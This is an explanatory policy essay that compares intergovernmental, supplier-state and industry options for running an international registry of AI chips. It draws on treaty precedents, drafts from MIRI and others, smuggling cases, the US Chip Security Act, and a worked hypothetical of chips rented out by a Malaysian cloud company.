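# Who should run an international registry of AI chips: an intergovernmental body, an industry consortium or a distributed system

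## What a registry of AI chips records and what running it involves

A compute registry records the owner and location of each AI chip, and it changes whenever someone makes, sells, moves, rents or scraps one. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors, are processors built for training and running large AI models. Training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of these chips, so a government that knows where they are also knows roughly who could build such systems. It could use that knowledge to check that other countries are keeping to a treaty on AI, or to enforce export controls, which are national laws that require a licence to send listed goods abroad.

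No international registry of AI chips exists today, although national and corporate tracking has grown quickly in late 2026, including through American legislation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty hardware-based ways to govern AI and classed chip registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. International proposals were still ideas or in early negotiation, so the institutional work seems harder than the technical work.

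### The entry and the events that change it

Each entry records a chip's unique identifier (a serial number or cryptographic key), type, owner, location and end user, meaning the company or person whose work runs on it. The type matters because the same number of chips can provide very different amounts of computing power. One of Google's TPU v7 chips can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much AI hardware the world has.

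A registry needs separate fields for owner and end user because they are often different companies. Most developers of leading AI models do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI notes in its data on chip ownership. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. For those rented chips, a registry that recorded only owners would list the cloud company but not OpenAI.

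In a hypothetical case, a factory in Taiwan makes 10,000 chips for a US designer. The designer sells them all to a cloud company in Malaysia, which rents them to a foreign developer. The cloud company later resells 200 of the chips and scraps 50. When somebody counts the remaining chips, 300 are missing.

A chip's registry entry begins when the chip is made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) would require registration at this point for every chip above a set level of performance. If a chip leaves the factory without an entry, later checks may never reveal a mismatch. The rules also have to specify whether the factory in Taiwan or the American designer files the report. The factory knows how many working chips it made, while the designer knows where it shipped them.

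A sale changes a chip's owner and usually its location. The buyer has to confirm the sale, because a dishonest seller could otherwise name a buyer who never received anything. Confirmation is easy enough to get for the original 10,000 chips, where both parties are large companies with much to lose. It could be harder for the 200 chips that the cloud company resells, which may go to a small firm that has never dealt with the register and may not know it exists.

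Relocation produces fewer records, because a company can truck servers between its own sites without an invoice or a second party who might report the move. In a rental, the chip stays in its rack and only the end user changes. Rental contracts last anywhere from hours to years, and a registry operator that logged every hourly rental would collect a vast amount of data about small customers for little benefit. The rules therefore need a minimum rental size or duration below which the cloud company keeps the details itself.

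A chip's entry closes when the chip is destroyed. Epoch AI estimates that a chip probably lasts between three and six years. Its sales totals include retired chips, which is reasonable because sales are growing so fast that retirements hardly change the totals. A registry operator has to track retirements, however, because the most convenient way to explain a smuggled chip's absence is to say it was scrapped. The operator therefore needs some proof of destruction before closing the entries for the 50 scrapped chips in the case.

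The remaining 300 chips may be in a storeroom, or they may have been diverted, meaning that they went to an owner, place or use other than the declared one. The register can identify only the last recorded holder in the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who has held a chip from the factory onwards. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making this last holder responsible for a diverted chip, so that every company along the chain has a reason to watch for diversion. Under that rule, the Malaysian cloud company would be responsible for the 300 chips if they were diverted, even if it was careless rather than complicit.

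| Chips | What happened | What the entry should show |
|---|---|---|
| 9,450 | Remain in Malaysia, on rent | Owner: cloud company. End user: foreign developer |
| 200 | Sold on | New owner, new location, new end user |
| 50 | Scrapped | Closed, with proof of destruction |
| 300 | Missing | Last holder: cloud company. Location unknown |

None of these fields shows what a chip computes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a separate kind of register for that, in which data-centre operators list each job they run, its size, and whether it trains a model or only uses one. The simplest version offers weak guarantees because an operator could split one large training run into several entries that look harmless. An ownership registry avoids this problem because it doesn't record jobs, but it can support only claims about who has the hardware.

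### Why chips can be tracked at all

Registering AI chips is much more feasible than registering every computer in the world, because few companies design the chips, even fewer can make them, and each chip costs enough to justify the work of registering it.

In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 65.5% of the computing power sold by the five main AI chip designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came next, and the two together made up about 87%. AMD and Amazon had around 5% each and Huawei about 3%. Huawei is Chinese, so a registry that relied on the cooperation of American designers would not cover its chips.

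Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) explains that Nvidia owns no factory and depends on other companies to make its designs. Only a few firms, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, run the most advanced plants, and a new plant often costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Keeping a registry entry for each chip should add little to that cost. Ansari warns, however, that the period in which manufacturing remains this concentrated is getting shorter, which is a reason to treat the present ease of tracking as temporary.

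There are also few large buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's method for estimating ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon owned the most AI computing power at the end of 2025, with Google first. A registry operator could therefore cover much of the world's stock of chips by dealing with a handful of companies. The other half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from a longer list of customers, which would probably include the Malaysian cloud company.

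Nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many chips the registry would have to record. Chip designers do not consistently disclose their sales, so Epoch AI infers them from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, and the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. It usually counts in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit performance by that of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running, assuming chips take three months to go into service. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a mid-2026 news feature by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, also cites Epoch AI but gives a figure of about 20 million *chips* in data centres. That figure may be H100-equivalents misreported as a number of chips.

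The difference matters more for a registry than for most uses of these numbers, because a registry's workload depends on the number of chips, which is growing more slowly than their computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in three months, while their combined computing power had doubled. Even so, 800,000 chips in a quarter would add nearly 9,000 entries a day to the registry for one product line.

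The whole market is growing rapidly too. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total sold to date, in peak 8-bit performance, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation by then made up half of it. The Russian technology site iXBT reported these estimates, again from Epoch AI, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Because so much of the stock is new, a registry that began with new production could soon cover most of the world's AI computing power without tracing older chips.

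### From a magazine article to a list of questions

An early popular version of the idea appeared in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. The writer, who worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argued that regulators needed to know who owned advanced chips, what the owners were using them for, and whether the chips were in countries that enforced the rules. A registry would record who owned the chips. Fewer than two dozen plants could make them, and manufacturers already gave them serial numbers that were relatively hard to remove. The registry's operator would only need to store each number with the owner's name and update the record at each sale. The writer compared this to existing records of nuclear material, shares and cars, and concluded that it was not technically difficult, though coordination and incentives would take work.

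The paper addressed who should run the registry in one sentence, which said that a government agency was the most plausible maintainer but that an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it. Part of the case for national control was that all the companies that designed advanced chips were based in the United States, which could therefore act almost alone. That argument is weaker now that Huawei is among the five largest designers.

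*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published the following February, gave the fullest early treatment, including an international AI chip registry among a dozen possible policies. Governments or other rule-makers would require producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could examine to find diversion and decide who was liable. Factories, assembly and testing firms, and end users such as cloud companies would help keep the chain of custody intact.

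Sastry and colleagues expressed less confidence about identifiers than the magazine article did. They wanted a physical mark added to each chip during production, but regarded how to do this cheaply without harming the chip as an open question. One candidate was a physically unclonable function, which identifies a device by features that nobody can copy. They worried less about "ghost chips", which a secret factory would make outside the system, because a plant anywhere near the state of the art is so hard to build. They thought a known factory was unlikely to under-report its output, and that instruments on the production line or a check on its purchases of materials could reveal it if it did.

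They did not recommend creating the registry at once. They disagreed about which of their dozen policies were desirable, and they said somebody would first have to work out what privacy interests tracking would infringe, how corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse the information, and how far the rules could exempt small consumers and concentrate on large operators. In partial reply to the privacy worry, they noted that governments already track border crossings and many payments. American businesses, for example, must report cash receipts above $10,000, which is less than the price of a typical AI chip. Limiting the registry to certain chips or to large volumes would also keep most individuals out of it.

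The question about misuse is harder to settle by adjusting a threshold, because it depends on who holds the information and who can stop them from abusing it. Sastry and colleagues left this open by writing about what "policymakers" might do and defining the word to include companies, standard-setting bodies and coalitions of governments as well as single states.

### Four jobs that need not go together

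Running the registry involves four jobs, and much of the disagreement over who should do it comes from treating them as one. The first is making the rules, which means deciding which chips count, who must report, how quickly, and who is exempt. The second is keeping the records, which includes receiving reports, matching the seller's version with the buyer's, correcting mistakes and securing the database. The third is deciding who may see which information. The fourth is checking that the records are true and punishing those who falsify them.

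Car registration divides the work among several institutions, and few people would want the record keeper to do all of it. A legislature writes the rules and an agency keeps the register. Privacy law limits who can look up a number plate, and police and courts deal with false plates.

Proposals for AI chips divide the jobs less clearly. In the *Asterisk* article, companies would probably also declare their large training runs to the registry's operator, which would give it a good deal of regulatory work. Ramiah and colleagues suggest a new international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, or Intelsat, a satellite operator that began as an intergovernmental organisation. Their plan is fairly centralised, but it would leave routine audits of large data centres to certified third parties.

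Here, *operator* means the organisation that keeps the records from day to day. The *supervisory authority* is the body that appoints the operator, sets its rules and can replace it. An industry non-profit could be the operator under an authority made up of governments. An intergovernmental agency could fill both roles, or hire a company to run the database.

Inspectors need the register to choose which chips to check, but they don't have to work for the organisation that keeps it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes random inspections at owners' premises to confirm that the owner still controls the registered chip and has not put it into a powerful unregistered cluster. Inspectors would also search for things the register leaves out, including undeclared clusters at data centres and production lines making unregistered chips at factories.

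Belfield argues that inspectors would not have to see every chip, because a data centre that can train a leading model needs so many of them. The Malaysian case partly supports this. After the resale and the scrapping, the register lists 9,750 chips at the cloud company, but 300 of them are not there. An inspector who picked 100 entries at random and asked to see those chips would have about a 96% chance of finding that at least one was missing. The inspector would still not know where it had gone, and a company that had lost only three chips would very probably pass.

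Each of the four jobs in this case could fall to a different body. The United States and Taiwan might agree on what to report, since their companies design and make the chips. A non-profit could store the entries. A committee with a Malaysian member might decide whether the American government, or anyone else, could see the name of the foreign developer that rents the chips. Inspection would probably need the consent of Malaysia, where the building is. Malaysia could punish the cloud company with a fine, the United States could refuse export licences for its next order, and the designer could decline to sell to it again. The non-profit would be the first to know if the records were inconsistent, but it could not impose any of these penalties.

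## The case for an intergovernmental body

People who want an intergovernmental body to run the registry argue that a non-profit has no power to inspect or punish anyone. Only a government can require companies to report their sales and punish those that don't, and foreign inspectors can enter a data centre only if the government there admits them. In a treaty, governments promise each other to use both powers.

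The United States has passed laws to carry out treaties before. After it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make sure that American companies complied. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both laws as precedents for a treaty on AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects AI much smarter than humans to threaten human extinction. It notes that a government looking for chips can demand sales records from distributors, question the technicians who build data centres, send the police after smugglers, and give asylum to an engineer who reports a hidden site abroad. An industry body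 could at most ask distributors for their sales records.

A treaty can also put rivals under the same rules. Scher and colleagues expect voluntary declarations to fail because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, think voluntary measures would break down because countries and companies have too much to gain by cheating. A registry inside the US Commerce Department would do little to calm Chinese suspicions, and the United States would trust a Chinese registry even less. If both countries belong to the organisation and its inspectors visit both, each opens its own buildings in return for inspections of the other's.

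Supporters can point to the record of existing international bodies. Ramiah and colleagues credit the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with uncovering undeclared nuclear work in Iran and false declarations by North Korea. They also note that the states in the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed virtually all the stockpiles they declared, under international verification. In the nuclear system, states accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The MIRI agreement would offer a similar deal. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while non-members normally could not buy them at all. This would give any country that imports its chips a strong reason to join.

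This argument shows more convincingly that governments must stand behind a registry than that an intergovernmental agency must keep it. Like the IAEA, such an agency would have no police. If it found a gap in the Malaysian records, it would depend on the Malaysian government to open the storeroom and punish the company, just as a non-profit would. The agency's advantage is that Malaysia would have promised in advance to do so.

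Taiwan is an awkward case for any treaty body, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for inspecting its nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could work for chip factories, provided that China did not object.

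### Three proposals

In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, made the mildest of the three proposals. In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, it asked the G7 countries to help found an International Compute Governance Consortium. Despite its name, the consortium would consist of states, which would govern it together. Any country could join, because the think tank thought a coherent international policy would be impossible without countries such as China.

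The consortium would keep a Global Compute Registry. Anyone who owned a large cluster of chips in a member state would have to report its location and capacity, and any transfer of part of it, especially to a non-member state. Owners who rented out chips would have to check each customer's identity, as banks do, and report who the customer was and what the chips were for. The consortium would use the data to write standards and would publish an annual estimate of the world's computing power.

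The plan includes no penalty for owners who fail to report and no voting rules for member states. The Centre for Future Generations pointed to a 2023 US executive order that already required similar reports from owners of large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A treaty would have been harder to drop, which favours the international version, though a consortium without penalties might not have kept the United States in for long either.

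Ramiah and colleagues propose a global compute supply registry, to which chipmakers, factories and suppliers would report how many chips they made, the chips' technical specifications and who bought them. A working group would decide which chips must be reported. It might include the American standards agency NIST, the European Commission's trade department and the main chip-producing countries, which the proposal lists as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not on that list, so the proposal would probably need to change before China saw the registry as neutral.

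Under this proposal, an international technical body would keep the registry, and inspectors would make regular and surprise visits to compare its entries with factory logs, customs papers and purchases by large cloud companies. If the records didn't match, the body would flag the discrepancy and leave the punishment to governments, which could fine the company, cancel its export privileges or shut it out of their markets. A second database would track each chip after its sale, though the body running it might have no formal authority over sovereign states.

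In the Malaysian case, each of the two registries would receive only some of the reports. The cloud company would tell the consortium that it had 10,000 chips, while the factory and the designer would tell the supply registry that they had sold it 10,000. Either set of reports would be easy to falsify alone. A body that received both could compare them, although the cloud company could still lose 300 chips after the first report and not report the loss.

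The MIRI agreement is far more ambitious and would ban anyone from training an AI model with more than 10^24 operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Its chip register exists to enforce that ban. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would run the register.

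Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would send the technical body a register of every "covered chip cluster" on its territory, and update it at least every 90 days. A covered cluster is any group of chips, in one place or networked together, with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a covered cluster. Governments would have to move all covered clusters into declared facilities that inspectors could reach, but companies could still own the clusters.

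The technical body would monitor new chips from the factory onward, including memory, testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips made in the same plants, for instance by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. A plant that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would need the council's consent to sell chip-making machines, even to each other, because otherwise a country could join, build factories and then leave. A member that left would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

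The authors say that the political will for such an agreement did not exist in 2025. They made that judgement before the talks on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in September 2026. They also describe a slower route in which the two countries start by tracking chips at home and making limited declarations to each other.

### The 10,000 chips under the MIRI agreement

Suppose Malaysia has joined the agreement and the 10,000 chips are H100s. The technical body would track them from the Taiwanese factory. It would need notice of the shipment at least 14 days before the chips left, and it would have to approve the transfer, as it normally would for a sale between members. The governments at both ends would agree on the route with the body, and inspectors could watch the chips arrive. Malaysia would then enter the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections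 in its register.

The draft does not require the register to list a chip's owner or end user, so a foreign developer that rents the chips might never appear in it. The developer would still have little privacy, because inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor what the chips were doing, and any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The agreement holds Malaysia responsible for the chips on its territory, which is presumably why company names matter less under it than they would to an export-control agency.

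If one buyer took all 200 of the resold chips, the chips would form a new covered cluster and would have to go to another declared facility. If the cloud company instead sold them to 14 buyers, none of whom took more than 15, no buyer would have a covered cluster. The technical body would have advance notice of the sales, but the chips would then drop out of the register. Malaysia would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice if someone gathered them again. One reason for the 16-chip limit is that smaller groups are hard to find.

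The 50 scrapped chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody would be allowed to destroy chips without supervision. The cloud company therefore could not explain the missing 300 by claiming it had scrapped them too.

If those 300 chips disappeared, Malaysia's next update might be almost 90 days away, which is too long to wait. By the paper's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations, so 300 of them, well connected, could do it in about 39 days. The people and cameras at the data centre would have to detect the loss first, and the register would be useful mainly as a record of how many chips should be there.

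Any member could then raise a formal concern. Malaysia would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation was poor, the council could order an inspection of a suspected site. Malaysia would have to open the site within 24 hours to a team that both it and the accuser had approved. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take chips away, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes as a last resort. The procedure deals almost entirely with Malaysia, which would have to punish the cloud company under Malaysian law.

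### Who could find against a powerful member

Now suppose that the 300 chips vanish from a data centre in Texas. Under the MIRI agreement, the council could not rule against the United States, because its decisions need the consent of both members and the draft does not require an accused member to abstain. Adding such a rule would not help much, because the council has only two members and China would become the sole judge.

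Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they think no agreement can work without both great powers. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would run its own checks. A country with credible evidence of a serious violation could take protective action without waiting for the council, which would only review the action afterwards. The agreement would therefore rely on shared evidence and the threat of retaliation to keep the two powers in compliance, whereas the council could rule against a country such as Malaysia.

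A closely related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposes a very different council with 15 seats. It comes from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold one seat each, and a conference of all the treaty's members would elect ten more states from different regions. Each seat would have one vote and no veto, so with all 15 present, eight states could send inspectors to the United States even if it objected.

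Two existing treaties have rules for challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another country's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, sets an easier test for the accuser than the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose test will apply only if that treaty takes effect.

| Treaty or draft | Votes on a challenge inspection | Can one great power block it? |
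|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it | No |
| Nuclear test ban | Needs 30 of 51 council members | No |
| If Anyone Builds It | Needs a majority on a 15-seat council | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Needs both the United States and China | Yes, if it is on the council |

The OPCW's rule looks the strongest on paper, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a great power would honour one. There is better evidence that majority voting can allow findings that a powerful state opposes. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end an international inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The next year the members of the OPCW, where Russia has one vote and no veto, decided by 82 votes to 24 that the organisation's staff could name those responsible. The decision did not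 create a way to punish them, and Ramiah and colleagues count weak enforcement against powerful or uncooperative states among the main limits of both the nuclear and the chemical systems.

Votes could also be weighted. In the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend mostly on how much money it contributes. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. For a chip registry, the effect would depend on what the weights measured. If votes were based on the computing power sold by each country's chip designers, the United States would have about 97% and China about 3%, counting only the five largest designers. China seems very unlikely to join on those terms. If votes were based on contributions to the UN budget, the United States would have about 22% and China about 20%, so either could veto any decision that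 needed 85%.

Rules that would allow a finding against the United States or China therefore also give each country the most reason to stay out. A 15-seat council would probably produce more honest findings about chips in Texas than a two-seat council would, but only if the United States joined. A veto would make joining safer, but the registry could then issue few official findings about the two countries that matter most.

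### How long treaty bodies take to start

Critics of treaty bodies say that they are too slow for a fast-moving technology, and the record partly supports them. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, and the agency was established in July 1957. Its board did not adopt its first inspection rules until 1961, after long arguments about how much inspectors should be allowed to see. Inspections began only after that, about five years after the statute was signed. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the agency was more than a decade old when the NPT gave it the larger job it is now known for.

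The chemical weapons organisation took almost as long, though in its case the delay came mostly from waiting for national ratifications. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), governments could sign the convention from 13 January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It could not take effect until 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, and a preparatory staff trained inspectors in the meantime. Inspectors were at an American destruction site in Utah by 1 June, four years and four months after the convention opened for signature but about five weeks after it took effect.

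Four years would be a serious delay for a chip registry. AI chips probably last three to six years, so many of those in use when the agreement was signed would be scrapped before an inspector could count them. If quarterly sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, which is far from certain, they would be more than 50 times larger by the end of the wait. The four years also exclude the negotiations, which can take longer than everything that follows. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

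Much of the delay depends on how many countries have to ratify. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty needed only the United States and the Soviet Union, which signed it in December 1987 and had inspectors at work the following July. The MIRI agreement could start about as quickly if only the United States and China had to ratify it. They would then have another 120 days to submit their first registers.

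A treaty body can also start work before every important state has joined. When the OPCW opened, Russia held the largest stockpile of chemical weapons but had not ratified the convention. The Acronym Institute reported at the time that the organisation's first director-general called persuading Russia to ratify his "top priority". Russia ratified later that year. The OPCW (2005) reported that its membership had grown from 87 states to 168 in eight years, and that it had made more than 2,000 inspections. A chip registry could likewise begin with willing countries and add the rest later, although its early records would contain little information about the countries that stayed out.

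The best answer to the objection that an intergovernmental body would be too slow comes from the nuclear test ban, whose monitoring system works even though the treaty is not in force. Governments opened the treaty for signature in September 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, still have not. Within two months of the opening, the signatories set up a jointly funded preparatory commission in Vienna and began to build a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Around 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories now operate, and the network picked up each of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

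Governments could set up a chip registry in the same way. A preparatory commission could agree on a standard form for entries, hire staff, build the database and take in reports from any country that already required its companies to file them. Doing this before ratification would save several years of work afterward. It might also help with ratification, because legislators could see what a working system cost and what it revealed.

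A chip registry could not collect data the way the test-ban network does. A nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground, the sea and the air, so a station in one country can record a test in another without anyone's permission. A chip in a storeroom emits no such signal, so the registry would depend on inspections and on reports from companies and governments. A provisional registry would therefore have its largest gaps in the countries with the most to hide. The test-ban network also took a long time to build, and it was still well short of complete when North Korea held its first test in 2006, ten years after the treaty was signed.

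The test-ban commission cannot inspect suspected test sites until the treaty takes effect, and its inspectors can only rehearse until then. A preparatory chip registry would be in the same position. If Malaysia's figures were 300 chips short, for example, the registry could detect the gap and tell every signatory, but it could inspect a cloud company's storeroom there only if Malaysia agreed.

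## The case for a register kept by the chip-supplying states

The supplier states are the countries whose companies design AI chips, make them or build the machines that make them. Supporters of a register run by these states argue that it could start without a universal treaty. The suppliers would only have to agree among themselves to make registration a condition of sale, and any country that wanted their chips would have to accept their terms. A buyer such as Malaysia would not have to ratify anything.

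Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists only five governments that would need to agree: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Countries that restrict nuclear exports have a harder job, because each type of equipment on their shared list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in producing an AI chip have only one. Taiwan's diplomatic status would also cause less trouble than it would for a treaty body, since Taiwan could set the same conditions as the other four under its own export law.

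The threat to withhold chips should also remain effective, because new generations replace old ones so quickly that a country could not stockpile enough to stay competitive for long.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts its members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not comply with safeguards on training the most powerful models. A new International AI Agency would write those safeguards and check compliance. Belfield thinks American allies would probably form the agency without China.

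The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases. In the first, the supplier states would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and log every transfer in a registry. Belfield suggests that a minimal registry could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied an American chip registry before the 2024 US election, concluded that the government could register new chips by dealing with two or three vendors, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips.

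Six companies could report reliably how many chips left the factory and how many went into the largest American data centres, but they would know much less about everyone else's chips. The Malaysian cloud company is not one of the six, so the record of its 10,000 chips would end when the designer sold them.

The second phase would close that gap by extending the chain of custody to every later holder. Auditors would make random visits to companies along the chain, from chip factories to data centres. Belfield's rule makes the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, but this gives a company whose chips have been stolen a reason to hide the loss. The registry would then depend on the auditors to discover it.

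In the third phase, the supplier states would require security features in the chips. One feature would verify a chip's location. Another would limit how fast chips exchange data, to prevent anyone from combining them into a large cluster. The states might sell these limited chips to countries they did not trust with normal ones. A third would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed certificate, which the issuer could withhold if the chip were stolen. Several parties could also share control, so that a large training run would start only if all of them approved it. These features need more research and would appear only in new chips.

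Members would refuse chips to countries outside the International AI Agency only in the fourth phase. Belfield's main worry is a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by having no safety rules. Supplier states with strict rules at home would have little reason to sell chips to a country that undercut those rules.

Belfield acknowledges that the plan could seem unfair, as the nuclear treaty does to some critics. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent having to follow rules that other countries wrote. China could see the agreement as a hostile act. Belfield replies that export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. China would probably find this unattractive, because it would have to open its data centres to an agency run by American allies.

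### How many chips already escape

The plan would give smugglers more reason to act, so its prospects depend partly on how well existing controls work. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that most assessments found some diversion but considered it relatively small. In 2026, however, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council until 2024, said in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that diversion through third countries was "real" and "big", and that the industry was not policing itself.

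Prosecutions provide the firmest numbers on chip smuggling. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that two Americans and a Chinese national had plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That works out to about $283,000 per chip, several times the usual price, so the 600 items were probably servers. If each server held eight chips, the plot involved about 4,800 chips at a more believable $35,000 each.

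Court cases can't be used to estimate the whole smuggling trade, because they leave out smugglers who weren't caught and include plots that may have failed. Subtracting the chips in known data centres from total sales wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, because Epoch AI's sales ranges are so wide that several hundred thousand smuggled chips could fit inside them. Public data therefore can't reliably establish what share of chips smugglers divert. A registry would help because it would record the last known holder of each missing chip.

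It can also be hard to tell smuggling from renting. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist that November. A Chinese company can use a chip in Singapore without anyone moving it to China, and a register that recorded only location would not reveal that use.

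### What governments had put in place by December 2026

The United States has come closest to building a register, through the Chip Security Act. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to the journalist Eastland. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

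Eastland's sources said the Chip Security Act had changed little in the final negotiations. The details here come from a June version that Huizenga offered in the House (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), and the final law could differ. Within 210 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would report to Congress on ways to detect diversion, and within 270 days it would propose rules. Within a year, it would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip exported or transferred abroad.

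That mechanism could be a periodic audit or stock count at the approved site. It could also be a regular statement from an American company, or another company that Commerce trusted, that it still had all its chips. A signal that checks a chip's location through a trusted server could qualify too, as could any other method that gave Commerce enough confidence. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different countries and companies. An audit might satisfy the law in Malaysia without creating any central record.

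The June text allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of each covered chip, its location and its current end user. For this record, the department could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip, and could verify who owned the chip. If Commerce used all these powers, it would hold something close to an international registry, although a single government would run it.

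Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company might have time to move evidence before the auditors arrived. The reporting rules have become weaker. Under the March version of the Act, the final rule would have required companies to report when a mechanism could not rule out diversion, but the June version lets Commerce decide whether to require this.

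Commerce would have few people to run a register. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would require ten full-time staff and cost $12 million through 2031. This covers writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but the estimate does not mention keeping the optional record. Ten people could handle thousands of new entries a day only if software did nearly all the matching.

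The chip industry has also questioned whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. A few weeks later, it announced that some foreign cloud customers would have to use its tracking software, which made the feasibility objection harder to defend.

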